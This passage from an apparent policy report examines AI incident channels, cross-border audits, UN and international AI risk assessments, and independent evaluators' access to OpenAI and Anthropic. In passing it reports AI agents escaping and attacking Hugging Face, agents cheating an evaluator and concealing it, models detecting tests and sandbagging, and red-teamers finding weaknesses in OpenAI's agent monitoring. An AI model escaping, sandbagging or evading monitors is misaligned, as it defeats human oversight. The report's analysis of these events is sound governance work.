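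The published terms do not define an incident, set a deadline or require either side to use the channel. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that either government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own country's models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

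Before the deal, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposed a voluntary channel, run by civilian agencies and limited to technical facts about shared dangers such as loss of control or the theft of a model. The two governments would use other channels for attacks that one blamed on the other. To count as an incident, an event must pose a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have qualified, because both companies were American and the loss was modest.

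They also explain why having a hotline is not enough. Calls on the existing one went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which would be too slow to help against software that can break into a system over a weekend. They recommend using the lines regularly on ordinary days, so that officials know one another before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly.

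If it works, the channel between Washington and Beijing could stop either government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, which may be the most dangerous misunderstanding possible. Other states would learn nothing from it. A council could offer them the same service, but Washington and Beijing would have little reason to send the council their most sensitive alerts.

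### Whether a record prevents harm

A council could not judge whether the record works by counting reports, because developers who trust the system will report more, and the count could rise even as AI gets safer. It would need a measure of harm that does not depend on its own reports, such as insurance claims or the breach notices that victims file under data protection law.

The council could then check, for each harmful incident, whether the record already contained the cause. Suppose AI agents carry out 50 serious break-ins in a year, and 30 of them use a kind of weakness that somebody had reported months before. In that case the reporting worked but the warnings failed, perhaps because nobody received them or had time to act. If only five use a known weakness, either the warnings are working or developers are not reporting what they know, and interviews with former staff could help to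 tell which. A fall in the total number of break-ins would be weaker evidence that the record was helping, since better models or better security could also cause it.

The most persuasive evidence for a shared record would be a few well-documented cases in which one laboratory closed a gap because a rival had reported it, and investigators later found agents trying to get through that gap. If no such cases appeared within a few years, and incidents kept following warnings, as the July incident at OpenAI followed the May warning, states would do better to spend the money on inspectors and response teams.

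## Sharing audits across borders

Unlike an incident record, an audit can find a danger before anyone is hurt. Few countries can audit a frontier model themselves, so most would have to rely on audits done elsewhere. How much they could rely on an audit would depend on what it contains and how much of it the auditors are allowed to share.

### What an audit contains

Auditors of a frontier model get test results, such as how many of 40 hacking exercises the model solved. They also know which version they tested, for how long, and whether the company had switched off the safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop misuse) for the audit. They judge those safeguards mostly by trying to get past them.

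The access conditions are the easiest part of an audit to publish, and the rest means little without them. Failing to get a nerve agent recipe out of a model is weak evidence of safety if auditors only spent an afternoon typing questions, and much stronger evidence if they spent two months with the safeguards off.

Test scores rarely reveal how a company built its model, so they expose few trade secrets. The test questions and the attacks that worked most need to stay secret. Scale AI, an American company, wrote 600 chemistry questions with the US government's testing institute and kept them private so that no model would have seen them in advance, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

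*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends sharing different amounts of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer that has to fix the problems. A council could adapt this into three levels of sharing.

| Part of the audit | Published summary | Confidential report to member regulators | Joint testing |
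|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Totals, with margins of error | Results for each task | The institutes produce them together |
| Access conditions | Yes | Yes | Every tester has seen them |
| Test questions | A description and some invented examples | Only for regulators that need them | Shared among the testers |
| Attacks that worked | Only the kind of weakness | Yes, over secure channels | Yes |
| How the company built the model | No | Only what bears on the danger | Only under managed access |

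A published summary would reach everybody, including ministries with no testers of their own. ISED wants evaluators to state, at a minimum, the purpose and method of the test, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for margins of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scored 87 may be no better. But readers would have to trust the auditors for most of what is in the summary.

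Sharing a confidential audit report would let another regulator check the auditors' reasoning, but it would also give more people instructions for an attack. The council would have to decide which regulators to trust with the report, and some members would resent the decision.

Joint testing reveals the most because each side watches the other work. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), they had run "separate but complementary tests" of the model's skill in biology, cyberattacks and software, and of its safety. Although the two countries are close allies, they did not publish everything they had, and released only the American results for biology.

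Rival states could share more in audits, with less need for trust, if the hardware kept each side's material secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that would let a developer supply a model and an institute supply a test without either seeing more than the final score from the other's side. The board warns that this would probably not withstand every attack by a determined state.

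### What the companies allow

Institutes mostly test unreleased models with the developer's consent, and the two sides do not usually publish their terms. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) commits members to share the results of their own evaluations only "as appropriate", so any member can decline to share them.

American law is more definite. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. When a federal laboratory works with a company under a cooperative research agreement, it may not release the company's confidential commercial information, and it can withhold sensitive joint findings for up to five years. The US institute therefore could not send a foreign partner a developer's training methods or a full description of its safeguards unless the developer consented or Congress changed the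 law. Even the developer's consent may not be enough, as the Trump administration showed when it blocked early access for Britain's institute.

A council could ask developers to agree in advance that any member institute may receive a defined set of findings. Developers would probably agree to share scores and serious dangers, which they may want other governments to know about. They would resist sharing anything a competitor could use.

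### The network's joint tests

The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

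In the first joint test, just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The tests included school mathematics and a set of questions in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that some of the tests were probably too easy for current models, but the purpose was to see whether three teams could run a test the same way. They learned that small differences in method can greatly change the results.

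Nine members, all but the US, ran a larger test in early 2025, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts, such as requests for help with tax evasion or for someone's private details. Another AI model scored the answers, and people who knew each language checked the scores. The checkers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. The scoring model disagreed with the checkers on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones.

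The same nine members then tested AI agents and published the results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In one half of the exercise, agents with simulated tools were given tasks that could lead them to commit fraud or leak private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%, averaged across languages. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, so a 46% score in one language has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

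In the other half, the British, European and Australian testers gave two open models hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. One model kept reaching its text limit, but doubling the limit brought almost no extra successes. The testers were more concerned about faults in the simulated computers, which appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts on one set of exercises and 40% of the other model's. The exercises were still solvable, but an institute that overlooked such faults could understate a model's hacking ability.

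The institutes disagreed mostly on matters of judgement. Some annotators saw harm where others did not. Seah and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Canada's Cantonese annotator doubted a rule that accepted an answer because it carried a warning, even though it gave details on making fake videos of a public figure. Another prompt was meant to tempt a model into breaching T. S. Eliot's copyright, which had already expired in Canada. In the agent test, the French contributors reported a 60% pass rate for one model in English and the Canadians reported 57%, perhaps because they treated unscorable answers differently.

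Members have since agreed on some principles, such as stating a test's aim in advance and making the test repeatable. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several matters they had not settled, including what evaluators should share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just its model. The network's first common guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July and covers only tests that a computer can score. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether a foreign audit should count.

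Anyone could download almost all the models used in the joint exercises, and the two later reports do not match scores to named models. The institutes have learned to run tests together, but these exercises did not require them to trust each other with a company's confidential information.

### Recognising another country's audit

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts a foreign audit in place of its own. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024), scientists from China and the West asked states to work towards mutual recognition for AI safety rules, even if the rules varied between countries.

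To recognise each other's audits, countries need common methods, so that a model would get the same result in each country. Their auditors also need to be about equally competent, because otherwise a developer could take its model to the weakest ones. A country relying on another's audit should be able to see the evidence, challenge the result by demanding a retest and, if necessary, stop recognising the other country's auditors.

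The US and the EU have met these conditions for drug factory inspections, but it took them about 20 years. They signed an agreement in 1998 and never fully carried it out. In 2012 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to rely on foreign inspections and to share trade secrets with foreign regulators. From 2014, American officials watched European inspectorates audit one another. A revised agreement took effect on 1 November 2017 for eight EU countries whose inspectors the FDA had judged capable. The FDA then assessed the others one by one, and the agreement covered all 28 members by 11 July 2019.

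Under the agreement, each side normally relies on the other's inspections of factories in the other's territory, but it can read the full reports and keeps the right to inspect a factory itself. The two sides don't recognise each other's approval of medicines, so each still decides for itself whether a drug is safe and effective.

This division would suit AI well. A regulator could recognise a foreign inspection of how a developer guards its models, controls its staff and handles incidents, because those things change fairly slowly, while still making its own decision on each new model. But the AI institutes have not published assessments of each other's competence like those the FDA made, and their staff and budgets differ greatly.

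Many AI auditors will be private, so regulators would also need to know whether they were independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, make payment depend on the findings, or have editorial control. A council could adopt those conditions almost word for word.

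### When the two sides do not trust each other

The US and China settled a long dispute over audits in 2022 without recognising each other's regulators. Since 2002 American law has required a public board to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the US. China kept the inspectors out for years, citing secrecy and sovereignty. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row. It later cut the period to two years. Well over 100 Chinese companies could have lost their American listings.

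On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. It let American inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting China, see complete working papers, keep what they needed and interview staff. They could view some personal data but not copy it. They worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, and on 15 December the board announced that it had had complete access. In its first reports, in May 2023, the board described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined. If Washington had accepted Beijing's assurances instead, investors might never have heard of these deficiencies.

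An AI council could copy the agreement's rules on who chooses the sample, what inspectors may keep and where they work. The UN's scientific advisers suggest neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together, which would serve a similar purpose to the Hong Kong offices. But China gave way because its companies wanted American capital, and Chinese AI developers depend less on American customers. Beijing would probably also guard a frontier model more closely than an accountant's files.

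### Audits with legal force

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the institutes much more power. Developers above a set threshold of computing power would need audits of their models, information security and management. The network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

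The institutes are far from being able to impose a pause, because their network has no power over companies. A pause would also require the other members to accept one institute's finding at great cost to a developer, and the members still disagree on how to score an answer in Cantonese.

Scholefield and colleagues know that the tests are immature, and cite a warning from Britain's institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as "safe". Earlier proposals also disagree on where to put the threshold, with figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations during training, a 10,000-fold range. The audits of security and management could start sooner, because other industries already have methods for them.

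Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Foreign regulators may want to accept these audits because they won't have to pay for them, but the auditors will be checking compliance with Illinois law. The EU's voluntary code calls for evaluations that others can reproduce and that hold up outside the test setting, as NAAIMES notes, so an Illinois audit might not satisfy EU regulators. Developers also release several models in a year, so an annual audit is better suited to checking how a company works than whether its latest model is safe.

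### Whether results transfer

Critics can object that a result in one language or for one version of a model is a poor guide to another. The network's own tests of safeguards in different languages mostly support this objection. Vij and colleagues found that protections outside English were usually a little weaker, generally within 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection against tricks was much worse in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one of the two models handled such attempts acceptably only about half the time. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

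A good result in another language can also mislead. In the agent test, one model appeared to handle private information more safely in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that it failed to finish some harmful tasks because it was worse at using its tools in Farsi. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improve.

The objection is weaker for dangerous abilities. If a model can explain in English how to make a virus more infectious, a terrorist in any country can ask it in English. Likewise, an attacker in Toronto can exploit a safeguard that is weak in Telugu. So a thorough audit should cover many languages, and no institute has native speakers of all of them. This is a good reason to share audits, with Kenya testing in Kiswahili, Japan testing in Japanese, and each relying on the other's results.

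Differences between versions are harder to handle. A company can retrain a model or change its filters in an afternoon, and a later version is not always safer, as OpenAI found with Astra 6.1. Recognition would have to cover one version with one set of safeguards, lapse when either changed, and be renewed after a short retest. Even then, the result might not hold outside the laboratory. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test.

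### Evidence for relying on a foreign audit

A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is easier to accept from a foreign institute than a finding that it lacks one. If a foreign institute reports that a model broke into a test network, another institute can check this by repeating the attack. If it reports that the model could not break in, the result depends on how hard the testers tried and whether their equipment worked. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti's claim about models that fail assumes that the test was carried out competently.

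Before relying on an institute's report that a model has no dangerous weaknesses, a regulator would need to know how often the institute misses them. The council could measure this by building 20 known weaknesses into copies of an open model and asking each institute to find them, without saying how many there were. If one institute found 18 and another found nine, regulators would have good reason to rely on a clean report from the first but not from the second. The council would have to repeat the exercise every year or so with new weaknesses, and in several languages.

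Institutes should also sometimes test the same unreleased model separately and compare conclusions only after each has reached its own. Agreement on a few well-known open models would not be enough, because testers can look up what others have found. The council could also check its incident record for models that passed an audit and later caused harm of a kind the auditors had tested for. If that happened more than rarely with one country's audits, other countries should go back to doing their own.

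## Who assesses global risk

An audit covers one version of one model, but some dangers don't come from any single model. Ten chatbots could each pass every test and together put a tenth of a country's young translators out of work. A global risk assessment covers harms like this, as well as dangers that many models share. The experts who carry it out judge how strong the research on AI is and report where researchers agree and disagree, but they leave policy to governments.

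The assessors usually test nothing themselves, so their work is limited by the quality of the audits, experiments and incident records they read. Much of what they add is a judgment of how strong that evidence is. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It also rates its confidence in a finding by how much evidence supports it and how well that evidence agrees.

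Research on AI seldom supports numbers like these. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel took this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The results may also differ because the American figure covers only young workers.

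### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's membership at 40 people, who serve three years in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, and shorter briefs when they think it necessary. Because their task is to synthesise existing research, they have no power to test a model or demand documents from a company. They must also leave out military AI, so a council that relied on them would have no assessment of autonomous weapons.

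No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 candidates.

The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the US asked for a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the US in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to the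 "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, Newsday reported.

The panel cannot make or enforce rules, so the charge of overreach is weak. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN published its criteria, but its own officials chose the candidates, and the Assembly voted on all 40 names at once. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

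Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement. The founding resolution gives no guidance on this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the members had to work out their procedures from scratch, although most were unfamiliar with the UN and they met mainly online.

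### What the panel has reported

The panel released its first report on 1 July, about three months after its members began work. It is preliminary, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The July report's main theme is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

The panel also explained why the evidence is thin. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested and could deliberately underperform, which would hide a dangerous ability.

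The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This probably helped the 40 members finish quickly, but a reader often cannot tell whether all 40 endorsed a sentence or only 30. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not yet shown how it secures its independence.

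The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, two months after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Besides the agents' escape, the panel reported that agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without a human directing the individual steps. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it described safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

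The United Nations' press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was more alarming. It says the panel found that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", although it gives overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel mistook a company's failure for a fault in its models. They say OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also criticise the panel for choosing this case first, for writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward, and for focusing more on technical remedies than on legal liability.

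They have a good point about framing, because the choice of a case can steer governments even when a brief recommends nothing. But liability would also depend on the kind of technical finding they play down. To decide whether a developer had been careless, a court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the danger, and this brief would make that harder to deny.

### The International AI Safety Report

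An older assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February. More than 30 people wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment on drafts but not change them. The countries listed include China but not the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

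The International AI Safety Report 2026 was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped subjects such as bias and privacy. It found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, mostly voluntarily. Testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use.

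They also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of tasks that agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would more than triple in a year, so readers of an annual report could be relying on a figure far below what current models can do.

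The two assessments are less independent than they look. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, served as senior advisers on the other report, and the panel cites that report for some of its claims. Agreement between them is therefore fairly weak evidence that both are right. A council that wanted an independent check would need a separate team, preferably including some known sceptics.

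### Whether governments approve the text

The most important choice in designing an assessment is whether governments must approve its content. For the IPCC, scientists write the full report, and government delegates then go through its summary line by line until they reach consensus. The authors attend to make sure each sentence still matches the science.

The procedure makes the findings hard for governments to disown. In August 2021 the delegates, including those of large oil exporters, accepted that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet. A government that disputed this in later negotiations would have contradicted its own delegates. But approval doesn't guarantee that governments will endorse a report elsewhere. In December 2018, two months after governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, the US, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate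 conference from "welcoming" it.

The IPCC's approval session took about two weeks in 2021, a small part of a cycle that lasts five to eight years. Government approval would add proportionally more time to AI assessments. Governments would want several weeks to read a draft before the session, so the UN panel's brief on Hugging Face might have taken four months instead of two.

Governments can also remove content during approval. In Berlin in 2014, they cut almost three quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter. He wrote that only text that made no government uncomfortable could stay in. The full chapter stayed intact, but ministers are more likely to read the summary.

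The same would probably have happened to some of the UN panel's findings. American delegates might have objected to the finding that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, and Chinese delegates to a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to states with tighter control of the media.

No government approves the panel's text, though the Assembly can give its views up to twice a year. The panel's scientists can still leave topics out themselves. In a message that the Millennium Project (2026) published in May, Bengio wrote that the panel was mostly concerned with current harms and inequality, and that there was "pushback" against more hypothetical dangers. He expected the report to mention deception by AI but not loss of control, though it ended up mentioning both.

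| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | 40 members whom the Assembly appoints | A team of more than 30 under one chair | Hundreds of scientists |
| What governments can do | Give views in the Assembly | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Approve the summary line by line |
| Pace | Yearly, with briefs in between | Roughly yearly | Five to eight years for a full cycle |
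| Who supports it | The UN, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila supply the staff | Mostly governments, through voluntary contributions |

Before the panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall suggested a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Under their *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an advisory council could amend the report, but each change would need a two-thirds majority. If 30 states sat on the council, 20 would have to agree to any change, so no single government could delete an awkward finding, though a large bloc could.

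Governments could agree in advance which AI abilities would be alarming enough to need a joint response, and let scientists determine whether a model had them. This would be better than having governments approve the scientists' findings.

### From a finding to a meeting

The leaders who signed the Norwegian-Finnish call want an institution that can bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, but the call does not specify who would declare that a model had crossed it. Guterres took note of the proposal when he backed the panel's brief, dpa-AFX reported.

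A developer would usually be the first to know about a risk, but announcing it could keep the developer's own product off the market. A national AI safety institute could run tests, though its government might want to protect a home company. The UN panel is more independent, but it relies on other people's research and its mandate rules out prescribing policy. If the panel declared emergencies, governments would also have more reason to fight over its membership.

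At the World Health Organization, a committee of experts advises on whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and the director-general decides. In July 2022 the mpox committee split nine to six against declaring an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. An AI council could work the same way, with testers from several institutes advising its head. One named person would then be responsible for the decision, and a divided committee could not block it.

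Evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would have to be specific. Suppose states set the threshold at breaking into eight of ten well-defended test networks without human help. One institute would report that a model had done this with its safeguards off, and an institute in another country would have two weeks to repeat the test. Because a model might detect the test and underperform, an escape or a real attack should also count as evidence. A threshold for AI that designs its own successors would be much harder to police, since most of the evidence would be in the developer's internal records.

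The head of the council would also have to decide how sure to be that a crossing is real before calling a meeting. A government makes a similar calculation when it decides whether to hold back in the race. Calling the meeting is worthwhile when p > C/(C + M), where p is now the probability that the crossing is real, M the harm from missing a real one and C the harm from a needless meeting. If M is 20 times C, p has to exceed only about 5%. But each false alarm would make governments less willing to come to the next meeting, which raises C. If M were only five times C, p would have to exceed about 17%.

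Waiting for a scientific assessment would take too long. The panel published its brief 118 days after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. Test results and incident reports would have to trigger the meeting instead, and the panel could explain afterwards what had happened.

Calling the meeting may be easy. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the secretary-general can already bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council, and France convened the council on AI in September without any agreed threshold. But states have not agreed on what they would do next. If they promised in advance to inspect their own developers' containment within 30 days of a declaration, the declaration would have some effect even if the meeting ended in disagreement.

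### Evidence that assessments change decisions

Governments often cite reports that support what they already planned to do, so counting citations would prove little about a report's influence. Close timing can also mislead. The Norwegian-Finnish call came out on the same day as the panel's brief, so the leaders had almost certainly settled their text before the brief was public.

British climate policy offers a better example. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC released its report on 1.5°C, ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the country's target. The advisers drew on the report, and in June 2019 Parliament raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. There were other pressures, including large protests, but the documents show that ministers asked for the advice because of the IPCC's report.

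The clearest evidence that an AI assessment changes decisions would probably come from countries that cannot test models themselves. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. If a health ministry about to buy a chatbot read this, asked for tests in its own language, and rejected the product because of the results, its files would contain proof that the assessment had changed a decision.

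Governments could make such cases easier to find by recording their AI plans before the 2027 report and publishing any changes a year later. According to Mila, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. During its 82nd session, which opens that September, the Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel, so supporters will have only a few months to find an example.

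## Staff, access and speed

To run its own tests or judge anyone else's, a council would need staff who understand frontier models, access to the models and to developers' internal evidence, and plenty of computing power. It would also need to finish before a newer model replaces the one under test. With enough money it could hire the staff and buy the computing power, but access depends on developers and their governments, and late access would delay the results.

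### The testers governments have now

Britain has the best-funded public testers. DSIT (2025), the British technology department, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it spends the money evenly over the three full financial years to March 2030, the institute will have £100 million a year. The institute employs more than 100 technical staff and lists people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its managers.

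Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about $10 million a year, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint, or roughly a ninth of the British figure. The comparison understates American capacity, because Energy Department laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains.

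When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people. That number is hard to compare with the British figure, because the office also enforces the AI Act and the 140 include lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The office also buys in some of its expertise, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with assessing AI safety.

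Governments struggle to match the laboratories' pay. The British institute offers cybersecurity researchers between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $190,000), according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. At the top of that range, £68,770 is base salary and £76,230 is a special allowance for technical talent. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who manages its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares.

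Many of the British testers took a pay cut to join, according to Mint. The work itself may be one attraction, since the institute's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, offers early access to several unreleased frontier models and "ample compute". A council without such access would find it harder to recruit good testers, even if it paid them well.

### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The evaluator METR examined both companies this year, and its work is the best evidence of what outsiders learn from deep access. From 21 July to 11 August, one METR researcher and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could read the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found several previously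 unknown weaknesses. Testers with only the finished product could hardly have found them, because customers never see the monitoring system.

OpenAI required the two researchers to have escorts on site and to work on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The company has since told them that it fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked the fixes. A foreign regulator would therefore have to rely on OpenAI's word.

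METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or three times as fast.

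Access changed this result. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

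The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A council with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

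Anthropic still withheld from METR a little information that it considered too sensitive, and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR's view of what might slow the company's progress changed several times as more detailed data arrived, so it has little confidence in its final view. If examiners had left after three weeks, they might have reported a view that later data contradicted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*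 (2026). This is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from a few cleared council officials, provided they could keep it secret.

Anthropic has accepted looser terms in a separate arrangement with METR. On 15 October, while the study of its pace was still under way, it announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company laptops and access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up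 with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. His objection has some merit. Two people found faults at OpenAI in three weeks, but a team that small could not show that there were no others.

More staff would not remove every limit on auditing. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is getting ahead of the science, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

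### Computing power and time

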